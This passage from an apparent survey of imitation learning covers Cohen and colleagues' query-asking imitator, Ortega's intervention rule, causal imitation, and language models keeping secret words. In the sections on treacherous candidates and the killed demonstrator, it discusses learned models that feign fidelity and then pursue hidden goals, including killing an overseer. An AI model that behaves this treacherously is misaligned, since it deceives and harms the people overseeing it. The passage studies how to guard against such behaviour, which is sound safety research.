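For a fixed t, this goes to zero as p does, so events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. Older theorems assumed a maximum cost per step. Cohen and colleagues object that people take the most trouble to avoid the worst events, so a careful person may have an extremely good reason for never doing something. A rise from one in a billion to 1% in the chance of a bad event should therefore worry us much more than a rise from 1% to 2%.

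But the bound in Theorem 5 is far too weak to be useful. It can fall below 1 only if p is smaller than e to the power −s^(1/3) t^(2/3), which is about 10⁻⁴⁶⁰⁰ in the colour example with 100 steps. A simpler argument gives a better bound here. No action is ever more than twice as probable as under the demonstrator, so B and C together have probability at most 2¹⁰⁰ × p, which is below 1 for any p below about 10⁻³⁰. Theorem 5 gives the tighter bound only after about 3s steps, or 360 million in the example. It does show that a guarantee of this form exists for tasks that never restart.

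### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues also ran the imitator on a small example, in which it does far better than the theorems require. A woman at an expensive travel agency chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Whenever a client needs a recommendation, she sends four yes-or-no answers to a colleague, who finds the restaurant:

- Should it have plenty of vegetarian options?
- Should it have a Michelin star?
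- Should it serve unfamiliar local specialties?
- Should it look good on Instagram?

Clients like variety, so she answers at random. Her probability of saying yes depends on the client and the question, and is always 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A candidate policy specifies all twelve probabilities, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 candidates. She has 17 possible actions, since she can give any of 16 combinations of answers, or do nothing when no client needs her.

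The clients notice if someone imitates her badly. A client quits if the restaurants chosen so far are more than 100 times as probable under some other set of probabilities as under the right one. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits the first time the restaurant doesn't have one.

With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator ran for 32,768 steps in each of 20 trials. It queried the woman about 487 times per trial on average, and no client quit. Clients need recommendations at three steps in eight, so she handled only about 4% of the requests.

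The imitator reaches this level slowly. After 1,000 steps of one run, one set of probabilities for the second client had nearly all the posterior weight. It gave a 22% chance to a starred, photogenic restaurant with few vegetarian options and no unfamiliar specialties. Another set, with about one four-millionth of that weight, gave the same combination 11%, so the imitator used the lower figure. When the imitator does this for every combination, the query probability for that client's next request is about 63%.

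If the candidates have equal prior weights, Theorem 2 puts the chance of ever losing the true policy from the top set at no more than about 5 in a billion. Theorem 1 is much less informative:

s = 17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁰

The sum of cubes over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 even if the imitator asks every time, so the theorem rules out nothing in this run. The trials went well because the replies quickly distinguished these particular candidates. Each one has fixed probabilities for each client, so every reply is evidence about all later replies to that client. It would take longer to detect a candidate that behaves normally for years and then changes.

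### When the true policy is not on the list

All five theorems assume realizability, which the travel agency example satisfies by construction. The assumption would fail if one client wanted a yes to some question half the time and the woman answered accordingly, because the candidates allow only probabilities of 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

The first "no" eliminates the candidates with a probability of 1. After that, every "yes" doubles the weight of 2/3 relative to 1/3, and every "no" halves it. Since the two replies are equally likely, the balance wanders up and down without settling. The imitator asks about a third of the time, until one kind of reply is 47 ahead of the other and the weaker candidate falls out of the top set. On average this takes 47² = 2,209 replies. The imitator then adopts 1/3 or 2/3, whichever happened to win, and never asks about that question again. (This treats the question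 on its own, ignoring uncertainty about the others.)

So the imitator can become certain of a wrong policy when none of its candidates is right. Cohen and colleagues accept that the assumption of a right candidate is infeasible in many real settings, since a computer model of a person will always differ from the person. They suggest that if the closest candidate makes certain bad events unlikely, the imitator probably will too, but they don't prove this.

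The list of candidates can be enormous. The paper's example is every program that computes a policy in time proportional to the length of its input, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit of program. But a long list gives each candidate a small weight, and α has to be smaller still. If the shortest program for the demonstrator had only 100 bits, w would be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Because s grows with 1/w and with the cube of 1/α, it would exceed 10¹²⁰. An exact version of the imitator would also have to run every member of the top set at every step, and the set could have up to 1/α members.

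The designers also have to guess w to choose α, which the paper recommends setting a few orders of magnitude below w. The paper offers no general method for guessing w, but it suggests having the demonstrator choose the first N actions in a row and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If half the candidates disagree with the true policy at each step, the true policy's weight nearly doubles each time, and twenty steps can multiply it by a million. But in the worst case, each step rules out only one candidate, and the weight hardly changes.

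### Why a human with a memory is unfair

Theorems 4 and 5 assume that the environment and the demonstrator are both fair. An environment is fair if the next observation depends on what the actions were and not on who chose them. A demonstrator is fair if their next action depends on the past actions and observations alone, so that

πᵈ(a | h) is the same for all values of the flags q in h

Without this, events may unfold differently even if the imitator always picks the right action. A client who responds differently to emails that arrive within a second is an unfair environment, because a machine can reply that fast and a person can't. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the online post that announced the paper, noted that a person and a machine taking the same action are physically different events, and that somebody might exploit the difference. Another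 commenter pointed out that a candidate could affect the world through the physical side effects of running it, which no theorem about its outputs can prevent.

A human who remembers being queried is not a fair demonstrator. Like the members of the household, they may act differently after writing a reply than after only reading it, which would make their policy depend on the flags. Theorem 4 compares the imitator's run with a run in which the human chose everything and would remember doing so, but the human the imitator learns from remembers only the queries.

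Private facts cause the same problem. Suppose the person has secretly chosen their favourite colour by tossing a coin, and ignores the imitator's answers. When asked again, the person repeats the first answer with probability 1 if they gave it themselves, but with probability 1/2 if the imitator gave it.

Suppose that the imitator's model of this policy is exact. It never queries, and at every step it gives each answer with the same probability as the person would at that point. When asked for its favourite colour, it says "red" or "blue" at random. When asked again, it also answers at random, because the person would be equally likely to say either after hearing the imitator's first answer. The imitator therefore contradicts itself half the time, although a person answering both questions never would. Theorems 1 to 3 still hold, with no errors and no queries, even though the transcripts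 are wrong.

The person could restore fairness by reading the record and standing by everything in it, including what the imitator wrote. If the imitator had said that their favourite colour was red, they would say so too. This works well enough for colours, but it would be strange to instruct the person to stand by whatever the imitator had said about the weather or their childhood.

### Candidates that wait for the right moment

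*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents the imitator as an answer to the danger that a trained model may have goals of its own. Training selects a model because it fits the data, so it could select one that predicts the person perfectly for years and then deliberately predicts something else when that serves its goals. Preventing this is called the inner alignment problem. The beings who simulate our universe in the argument about malign priors are an extreme case of such a model.

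Taking the minimum helps because the treacherous candidates can't outweigh the true policy. If the true policy is in the top set and gives an action zero probability, the minimum for that action is zero, however many other candidates give it a high probability. The imitator has to query the person instead, and the reply removes the candidates that were certain of a different action.

The longest argument under the post was about how many queries this protection requires. One commenter imagined N equally probable candidates, only one of them correct, and N decisions. At one decision, all the wrong candidates predict the same catastrophic action and only the true one predicts something else. At each of the others, a single wrong candidate differs from the rest, which predict the correct action. The imitator sees one candidate differing from the rest every time, so it can't tell the decisions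 apart and has to query N times. The number of queries must therefore grow at least in proportion to 1/w. The total prediction error of a full Bayesian mixture grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, but in this example the mixture would have taken the catastrophic action because most candidates predicted it.

Cohen agreed, and added that his proven bound was worse than this. But he found the case far-fetched. He expected that, early on, at least half of the candidates that outweigh the true policy would fail on something as ordinary as the next paragraph of text, so the true policy would gain weight quickly. Later, how serious the problem was would depend on the prior weight of the treacherous candidates relative to the true one.

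The commenter thought this ratio could be enormous. If models are a trillion bits long, an honest one might easily need 100 bits more than a treacherous one, which would give the treacherous models about 2¹⁰⁰ times its weight. Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter, because a treacherous model has to compute both what the person would do and when to betray them. The commenter replied that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, because a short program can generate a long one and run it, just as a few lines of code can print a million digits of pi.

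Another participant sketched a cheaper rule, for a person who never acts at random and has only two possible actions. It assumes that the true policy has a prior weight of at least δ and that all the treacherous candidates together have at most ε. The imitator discards every candidate below δ. It then takes an action without asking if the candidates for it outweigh those against it by more than ε, or if nobody is against it. At first, each query removes about half of the remaining weight. Once only about ε is left, each query removes at least one candidate, and there can be no more than ε/δ of those. The total number of queries is roughly

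log(1/ε) + ε/δ

With ε = 1/1,000 and δ = 1/1,000,000, that is about 1,010 queries. If ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰, the rule is as useless as the original. The first commenter guessed that the number of queries might rise to around (ε/δ)² if the person behaves randomly.

### The killed demonstrator

A separate thought experiment tested the choice of α. A demonstrator works alone with the machine and keeps a hammer to smash it if it misbehaves. Every candidate except the true one has some private goal and knows about the hammer. These false candidates therefore do exactly what the demonstrator expects until the demonstrator is distracted, and then they all choose to kill the demonstrator.

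If the true policy is in the top set, the imitator asks the person what to do, and the person does not choose to be killed. Cohen confirmed this reading. Queries become rare, but the imitator still asks when it needs to, because it queries whenever a policy in the top set disagrees with the others.

The commenter then supposed that 10¹⁰ candidates start with equal weights and that α is 10⁻⁴. No candidate has made a mistake yet, so the weights are still equal. The candidate in nth place has a share 1/n of the combined weight of the first n, so only the first 10,000 are in the top set. If the imitator breaks ties at random, the true policy is among them with a probability of one in a million. If it isn't, the top set is unanimous, and the imitator kills the person without asking.

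Afterwards, the candidates predict different next actions, so the imitator queries the demonstrator, who is dead. It records each silence as a choice to do nothing. Candidates that predicted anything else drop out, and eventually the imitator does nothing too. Its behaviour has converged to the demonstrator's, but only because it changed what the demonstrator would do.

This is consistent with Theorem 2. With α = 10⁻⁴ and w = 10⁻¹⁰, the lower bound on the probability, 1 − α/w, is a large negative number, so the theorem gives no guarantee. If α is 10⁻¹¹, all the candidates are in the top set and the person survives. The commenter accepted that the method works in this case if the list is finite and includes the real policy.

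### Neural networks and repeated imitation

The researcher who coined the term "inner alignment" first objected that the paper assumes the problem away by assuming a perfectly Bayesian imitator. He withdrew the objection after another participant explained that the Bayesian rule represents the process that selects models, and that the models themselves can still be treacherous. He continued to doubt that the result would apply to neural networks. Ordinary training searches locally and ends up with one network, which he compared to keeping only the candidate with the highest weight. That leaves no set of top candidates in which an honest one could disagree with the others.

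One could train many networks from different random starting points and query the human when they disagree. But networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes, and the imitator won't query if they all make the same one. Cohen agreed that this could happen and claimed only to have solved the problem in theory, for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

Some participants also wanted to use the imitator in Christiano's amplification, where each new machine imitates a person assisted by the previous machine. Small errors could then build up from round to round. One participant answered that the extra rounds only make the total period of imitation longer, so a smaller α would compensate with limited drawbacks. Cohen thought one could chain the bounds together but that they would certainly grow.

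According to another comment, Christiano's tree of copies may need a stronger bound. With N copies, each might have to keep the probability of catastrophe within a factor of 1 + 1/N of the real person's. Cohen had not proved such a bound, but he was 75% confident that the weakness was in his proof and not in the imitator.

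## Ortega's rule: an agent's own actions are not evidence about hidden facts

Cohen and colleagues' imitator never counts its own actions as evidence about the demonstrator's policy. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, who work on the theory of adaptive agents, gave a general reason for such a rule in 2010. An imitator makes a mistake if it draws the same conclusions from its own actions as from a person's, because a person's actions often reveal something the person knows, while the imitator's own actions can't reveal anything it doesn't already know.

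### Two boxes

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an example involving two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows which box holds the prize and opens that box. The imitator learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

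We can correctly predict from the recordings that the expert will open box 1 with probability 1/2 and will find the prize in whichever box they open. Now suppose the imitator takes the expert's place and picks a box at even odds, say box 1. If it then applies Bayes' rule as though the expert had picked that box, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, because the expert always opens the box with the prize. But the true probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

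Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows. The ordinary posterior multiplies the prior by the probabilities of both the action and the observation:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The intervention posterior leaves out the probability of the action:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) comes from the theory of causality. It means that someone set the action without knowing θ, which breaks the link from the hidden fact to the action. The two rules give these probabilities that the prize is in box 1:

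| What has happened | Ordinary posterior | Intervention posterior |
|---|---|---|
| The imitator has picked box 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| It has opened the box and found the prize | 1 | 1 |
| It has opened the box and found the frog | undefined | 0 |

The ordinary posterior is undefined in the last row because the expert never opens the box with the frog, so neither arrangement fits what happened.

Over a longer history, the intervention posterior is

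w(θ | h) ∝ w(θ) × ∏ P(oₖ | hₖaₖ, θ), multiplied over the past steps k

The imitator still needs to know its own actions, because a frog means something different in box 1 than in box 2. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) describes the rule as treating actions as if the agent had known them beforehand. If the imitator can see θ, it has nothing to infer, so the two rules agree.

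### A lever that gains credit by failing

Self-delusion can occur even when the expert makes mistakes. Swamy and colleagues saw cloned imitators stick to the first lever they pulled in a five-lever game based on one by Ortega and colleagues. In the original game, the expert pulls the correct lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The correct lever pays out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%.

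Suppose the imitator starts with lever 3 and gets nothing. The ordinary rule raises the probability that lever 3 is correct from 20% to 33%, because it treats the pull as stronger evidence than the missing payout. Under this rule, the imitator can become more confident in a lever each time it fails to pay out. The intervention rule instead lowers the probability for lever 3 to 8%.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls under each rule, and lever 1 is always correct. With the ordinary rule, the three runs settled on levers 1, 3 and 2. With the intervention rule, 14 of the 15 pulls in the last five rounds of the three runs were of lever 1. Three runs are very few, but Swamy and colleagues averaged their results over 100 trials.

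Ordinary cloning produces a policy that follows the ordinary rule, treating its own actions as evidence about hidden facts. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network with a memory on unlimited recordings of Ortega's lever expert. The network's probabilities closely followed the ordinary posterior both on the expert's runs, where that posterior is right, and on the network's own runs, where it is wrong.

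The two rules soon agree if the surroundings quickly reveal the hidden fact, because the observations then outweigh the actions. They differ widely when the expert acts predictably and the surroundings are noisy. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of drivers who slow down when the forecast warns of ice. A self-driving car without the forecast might treat its own high speed as proof that the road isn't icy.

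Language models face the same problem when they continue their own text, because the people who wrote the training data often knew things they did not write down. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who write such a name usually know who the author is, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author and build its later sentences on it. Ortega and colleagues add that retraining on such text would confirm the mistake.

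### Training with counterfactual answers

With a short list of hidden facts and a model of the expert for each, an imitator can compute the intervention posterior directly. A neural network usually has neither. Ortega and colleagues propose a way of training one to behave as if it used the posterior, which they call counterfactual teaching:

1. Draw a hidden fact at random and show it to the expert but not to the imitator.
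2. Have the imitator give a probability for each action, then draw its own action from those probabilities and carry it out.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done at this point. The imitator's loss is −log of the probability it gave to that answer.
4. Let the surroundings respond to the imitator's action, score the imitator's prediction of the response in the usual way, and continue from there.

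The expert's answer affects only the loss and does not enter the history. The training algorithm must also treat the imitator's sampled action as fixed, so that it adjusts only the probabilities.

This works because the imitator chose its actions without seeing the hidden fact. Given the same observations, those actions are therefore equally common under every hidden fact. So among all the training runs that reach the same history, the hidden facts occur in the proportions of the intervention posterior. The imitator minimises its loss by matching the expert's average answer over these runs, which is the policy that the intervention posterior implies.

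Suppose the player in the box game gets a second turn. The imitator finds the frog in half the training runs where it opens box 1. The expert then always answers "box 2" for the next turn, so the imitator learns to switch. It could not have learned this from recordings of the expert, because they never show a frog.

The procedure resembles DAgger but fixes a different problem. DAgger was designed to correct mistakes that shrink as the imitator gets better at predicting the expert. Self-delusion remains even if the imitator predicts the expert perfectly, because it comes from how the imitator uses its predictions.

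Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who knows the hidden fact and is available throughout training. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem to do the same from recordings alone. If the imitator's action differs from the recorded one, nobody knows what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that begins with the imitator's action doesn't help, because the hidden fact may have been different there.

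Vuorio and colleagues proved that recordings can be enough under strong conditions. The hidden fact must stay the same throughout each recording. There must also be infinitely many recordings, each infinitely long, and in each one the expert must keep trying every action in every state. The imitator can then estimate from each recording how the surroundings respond and how the expert behaves. It compares the responses it gets with those in each recording and copies the expert from the recordings that match. The box game doesn't meet these conditions because the expert never opens the wrong box.

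Their practical method lets the imitator explore and trains a network on that exploration to infer the hidden fact. The imitator's own actions don't depend on the fact, so the network learns to infer it from the environment's responses alone. The method then applies this network to recordings of the expert and clones the expert's behaviour given the inferred fact. In one test, only the expert knew whether two of a simulated spacecraft's engine controls had been swapped. The method matched DAgger on two of three such control tasks and came close on the third, while ordinary cloning did much worse.

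Douglas and colleagues tried an easier remedy, retraining a model on its own attempts. They first trained a small model on recordings of players who knew the code to a padlock with 15 switches. Part of the code was the same in every game, but the correct settings for the last five switches changed. The model predicted that the lock would open once it had set those five, even though its settings were guesses. They then trained it on its own games, marking the ones where the lock stayed shut. The divergence between its predictions of success and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining corrected its confidence in its guesses but could not give it the code.

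### The universal imitator

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) extends the intervention rule to a list of hypotheses that includes every program able to generate a transcript of actions and observations step by step. A program's prior weight can halve with each extra bit of length, as in the Solomonoff prior. Only the observations change the weights, as in the intervention posterior above, and the imitator draws its next action from the resulting Bayesian mixture.

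But if actions never count as evidence, it is unclear how the imitator could learn to act. Two programs might predict the same observations but choose different actions, and nothing the imitator did could show which was right. Ortega solves this by having the world, which here includes any demonstrators, sometimes act in the imitator's place.

Suppose the world produces an endless series of questions, and a coin toss decides whether the world or the imitator answers each one. If the world answers, the answer is an observation and counts as evidence. If the imitator answers, Ortega compares its answer with a target, "the action the world would have emitted in the agent's place".

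Let ρ be the probability that the imitator has to fill a space, and suppose that ρ/(1−ρ) never exceeds some number r. Let w be the prior weight of the program that truly generates the world's text. Then, in nats,

E[Σ KL(target‖imitator)] ≤ r × ln(1/w), summed over all the answers that the imitator writes

The mixture gives the world's text at least w times the probability that the true program gives it, so its total log loss on that text exceeds the true program's by at most ln(1/w). This limits the divergence at the spaces the world fills. A coin toss decides who fills each space, so the divergence at those spaces is representative of the divergence at the imitator's spaces. If the imitator's turns are at most r times as likely as the world's, the expected total divergence over the imitator's turns is at most r times the expected total over the world's.

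If the true program has 100 bits and the coin is fair, the bound is 69 nats. When each question has a single correct answer, the imitator's expected number of wrong answers over the whole endless series is also at most 69. If the imitator fills 99% of the spaces, the limit rises to about 6,900.

These numbers are far smaller than Cohen and colleagues' bound, which exceeded 10¹²⁰ for a demonstrator of the same length, but the guarantee is also weaker. Cohen's imitator asks for help when its top candidates disagree, whereas Ortega's coin flip doesn't depend on whether they disagree. If most of the weight is on programs that would give a disastrous answer, and the coin gives the turn to the imitator, the imitator will probably give that answer, and this counts as one mistake among the theorem's 69. Ortega states that the results are not safety guarantees. Also, no computer could run the exact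 mixture.

The bound also depends on how the world reveals its answers. The coin's bias may depend on the visible past, but the toss must not depend on the upcoming answer. A teacher who looks at each answer and writes out only the easy ones breaks this condition. The imitator must also be unable to tell beforehand whose turn it is. If the words "your turn" preceded every space the imitator had to fill, a program could be right everywhere except after those words and still fit all the evidence. Because r is finite, the world must keep filling at least a fixed share of the spaces forever, whereas Cohen's imitator asks less and less often.

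The theorem also assumes that the world's next output depends on the text so far, not on who wrote it. This holds if the prize stays in box 1 for the whole run, because "open box 1" then always leads to the prize. But if someone hides the prize at random before each round and only the expert knows where it is, "open box 1" leads to the prize every time the expert writes it and only half the time when the imitator does. No program of the kind Ortega assumes behaves like this, so the theorem does not cover an expert who has new private information in every round.

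### Which facts an imitator can settle by choosing

The intervention rule seems to conflict with consistency. In Thompson sampling, a simple way to follow the rule, the imitator draws one hypothesis from the posterior, acts on it, and draws again at the next step. If someone asks the imitator twice where the prize is before anyone opens a box, it names two different boxes half the time, which the expert would never do.

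The imitator can prevent this by drawing one hypothesis and keeping it. Until new evidence arrives, doing so is equivalent to updating on its own outputs, as in Cohen's repair of the household imitator. But half the time, the hypothesis it keeps is false. If it keeps the hypothesis even after the box is open, it will still say the prize is in box 1 while looking at the frog. In the lever game, it would stay with one lever for the whole run, whatever the payouts, and be wrong in four runs out of five.

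Ortega's rule depends on the direction of causation. In the box game, the position of the prize causes the expert's choice. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the choice came first and determined where the prize was, picking box 1 would put the prize there. In that case P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ | a), so the imitator should be certain that the prize is in box 1 after picking it.

Someone with no settled favourite colour might say "red" on a whim and from then on regard red as their favourite. Because the answer created the preference, an imitator that has said "red" can safely treat red as the settled favourite.

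| Hidden fact | What determines it | What could contradict the imitator | Can it settle the fact by choosing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colour of someone who decides when asked | Their first answer | Nothing | Yes |
| Side on which to pass a barrel, if both are clear | The first steering movement | Nothing | Yes |
| A particular person's lifelong favourite colour | Their past | Friends and old letters | No |
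| Which box holds the prize | Whoever hid it | Opening the box | No |
| Whether the road is icy | The weather | A skid | No |

An imitator can therefore sample its own preferences and plans once and keep them. For facts that don't depend on its choices, it can keep probabilities that only observations change. A driving program could then commit to passing on the left without becoming more confident that the road is dry.

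You can't tell from the recordings alone whether the action causes the hidden fact or the hidden fact causes the action. In both the colour and the box examples, the action and the hidden fact always match, and each of the two matching pairs occurs half the time, so the probabilities are identical even though the causes run in opposite directions. The designer has to supply the causal knowledge, or the imitator has to learn it by experiment.

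Statements about facts of the second kind remain awkward. After saying that the prize is in box 1, the imitator can repeat this for consistency while still giving the frog a probability of 1/2. But the expert would bet their savings on box 1. If the imitator copies the expert's bets as well as their words, it matches the expert's transcripts exactly until the box is opened, and then loses its savings half the time. If it bets cautiously, it no longer acts like the expert. The imitator can avoid this dilemma by asking the expert, if the expert is available.

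One can also make the opposite mistake and treat something one controls as a fixed fact. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and all other sequences lose. A model learns from players who choose at random, and its designers then ask it for the moves of a winner. Two-thirds of the players who won started with a heart, so the model starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. This is a mistake because after a first diamond, the model would choose two more and win.

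The model acts as if a random player will make its later moves. Retraining it on its own winning games gradually corrects this, raising the probability of starting with a diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining leads to an optimal policy in the limit if the model initially gives every action nonzero probability. The resulting policy is better than the players' policy, so it no longer imitates them.

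### Demonstrators who see more than the imitator

An imitator that avoids self-delusion still lacks the expert's knowledge. If the imitator can open only one box, no policy lets it find the prize more than half the time, while the expert always finds it. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim worked out when an imitator can do as well as a demonstrator who sees more than it does in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2020).

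Their starting point is a causal diagram, in which arrows show what directly affects what. X is the action, and Y is the outcome that matters, which the imitator does not see. The demonstrator's performance is imitable if one can compute a policy π from the recordings such that

P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every world that fits the diagram. In words, the outcomes have the same probabilities when the imitator acts as when the demonstrator did. This compares outcomes and says nothing about whether the actions match.

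Behavioural cloning works in the simplest case, where the imitator sees everything that directly affects the demonstrator's action and no hidden influence acts on both that action and something else in the diagram. The field usually assumes this case, and *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the standard guarantees for cloning depend on the demonstrator and the imitator having the same inputs.

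When the demonstrator sees more than the imitator, we can test whether the performance is imitable by deleting the arrows that leave X, so that the action no longer affects anything. The performance is imitable if and only if, in this altered diagram, X and Y are independent given some set of facts Z that the imitator can see. The imitator should then choose each action x with probability P(x | z). In other words, apart from the effect of the choice itself, everything that links the demonstrator's choice to the outcome has to go through facts that the imitator can see.

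Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with drones that film motorway traffic from above. The recordings show the cars' positions and speeds but not the brake lights, which the drivers use to decide how to accelerate. In a simplified version with yes-or-no quantities, the right action depends on both the position and the light. The drivers always choose it and score 1. An imitator that takes each action exactly as often as the drivers do in each position scores 0.5. If the light affected the drivers' actions but made no difference to the outcome, the imitator could ignore it and do equally well.

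The "only if" applies when the diagram is all one knows. Particular recordings can make imitation possible even when the diagram alone does not. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the demonstrator succeeds 82% of the time, and one can calculate from the recordings that a policy that always takes action 0 would succeed equally often. The demonstrator takes action 1 in 18% of cases, so this policy matches the demonstrator's success rate but not its behaviour.

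Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, extended the condition to tasks with many decisions, where the past can make up for what the imitator cannot see. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of hidden facts: those the expert sees, which an imitator may be able to infer from the history, and those the expert does not see either, which create misleading correlations in the recordings.

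Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, found the sequential condition impractical for tasks with a thousand or more steps and replaced it with an approximation that uses a short window of time. In one of their tests, a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. The imitator can't see which way the robot faces, but it has a compass that the wind disturbs. In the recordings, the compass reading is correlated with the expert's turns. When the wind changes, an imitator that relies on the compass walks into walls.

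Methods that used all the inputs had success rates near zero across the mazes and similar tasks. Tagor and colleagues' methods, which leave out misleading inputs such as the compass, reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average. The strict condition for imitation did not hold in the maze because the robot's direction stayed hidden, but the robot could still steer well enough using the remaining inputs. The researchers had built these tasks, so they already knew that nothing in the maze depended on the compass.

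## Language models asked to answer as one person

Most imitators in everyday use are language models. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, developers fit the model to text by millions of people. When someone then asks it to answer as one particular person, the model has to infer from the text who that person is.

### An author inferred from the page

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, define a language model as a conditional probability distribution

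P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

The w's are tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The tokens after the bar are the context, and the context window is the most text the model can take in at once. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. So pretraining is behavioural cloning on the full history, provided the history fits in the window.

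Unusually for imitation learning, the demonstrations are text by many authors, and often nothing on a page identifies the writer. The author is then a latent variable, and the best prediction is an average over everyone who might have written the page so far.

Suppose doctors write a tenth of the posts on a medical forum and patients write the rest. If a doctor is 30 times as likely as a patient to write a particular opening paragraph, then seeing that paragraph raises the probability that the author is a doctor from 10% to 77%. The predicted probabilities for the next word should then be a weighted average, with 77% of the weight on what a doctor would write and 23% on what a patient would. The network doesn't have to do this calculation explicitly, but it minimises its loss by giving the same probabilities.

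Suppose a page begins "My name is" and twenty names are equally likely to come next. The model samples one, say "Anna". Because the name is now in the context and narrators rarely change their names, the model keeps answering "Anna". A separate conversation doesn't include the first one, so the model samples again, and the two names match only one time in twenty. Wei Dai worried about an imitator that gives a different name each time someone asks. The model behaves this way across conversations, but not within one unless the name drops out of the context window.

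Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a good predictor has to simulate an author's surroundings as well as the author, because what people write depends on what is around them. They compare the training data to a camera's view, which shows only part of the world and leaves the model to infer the rest. For example, a model might read that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. If it knows little about him, it may infer that he went home to his family, but if it knows that he grew up in the Bay Area, it may infer that there was an earthquake.

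With a prompt, a user can condition a language model on what a page shows, but not directly on a fact about the world. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of conditioning an observation conditional. Given the heading "An interview with Marie Curie", the model should continue with whatever usually follows such headings, which could be a real transcript, a school exercise or a parody. Even a web address attached to the text might be false.

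### Twenty questions

A pretrained model becomes a chatbot when developers place a description of a character, and often some sample dialogue, before the user's first message. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the model then maintains a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far, which they call a superposition, and each new line narrows the distribution. They find it misleading to compare the model to an actor who has studied a part, because the model never commits to one well-defined character. They take no position on whether the network represents these characters internally.

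They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, asks some yes-or-no questions, and then gives up. The chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits all the answers. A person who had thought of an object at the start would name the same one each time.

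*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the game into a web application for students and compares the chatbot to the players in a version described by the physicist John Wheeler. Those players don't agree on an object beforehand and only have to avoid contradicting earlier answers.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a stricter form of the test. A standard model's internal state depends only on the text it has processed. In a game where the model is meant to have chosen a secret number, a program always picks the model's most probable token until the user asks for the number. Every run then has the same text and internal states up to that point. If the program draws the final answer at random and different runs give different numbers, the earlier states cannot have determined which number each run would give. Getting the same number every time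 would not prove an earlier choice, because the question changes the model's state before it answers.

By Kuhn's theorem, a chatbot with no secret object in mind could match a person's joint distribution over answers exactly within a single conversation, if it gave each answer the right probability given the earlier ones. The regenerated reply reveals that the chatbot has no object in mind because it answers again from the same point in the conversation, which nobody can make a person do.

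### Secret words and numbers

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove that an agent that sees only the public conversation can't answer according to one fixed secret while the conversation leaves the secret open. Suppose two words still fit the conversation and the next guess would distinguish them. The two words require different replies, but the agent's reply probabilities are the same whichever word is the secret, because it sees the same conversation either way. By Kuhn's theorem, the agent could still play a convincing game without a fixed secret.

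In their experiment, a model hosted a game of Hangman for four turns. The researchers then split the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular one of five candidates, including the one the model had revealed. The model passed if it had not leaked the word earlier and said yes to that word alone. The pass rates over 50 games were:

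| What the model keeps between turns | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Its private reasoning as well | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| A short private note, rewritten each turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

Even a perfect imitator without private memory would do badly on this test. If five words are equally likely and every branch draws its answer separately, the chance of one yes to the revealed word and four noes to the others is

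1/5 × (4/5)⁴ = 0.08

So the low scores show that the models had no stored word, but they don't show that a player would have noticed anything wrong.

In the same test, the models played a patient with a hidden illness, as they might for a medical student practising diagnosis. The pass rates were 2% to 26% without private reasoning and 16% to 82% with it. Private reasoning was not always enough, and one of the models often gave the illness away.

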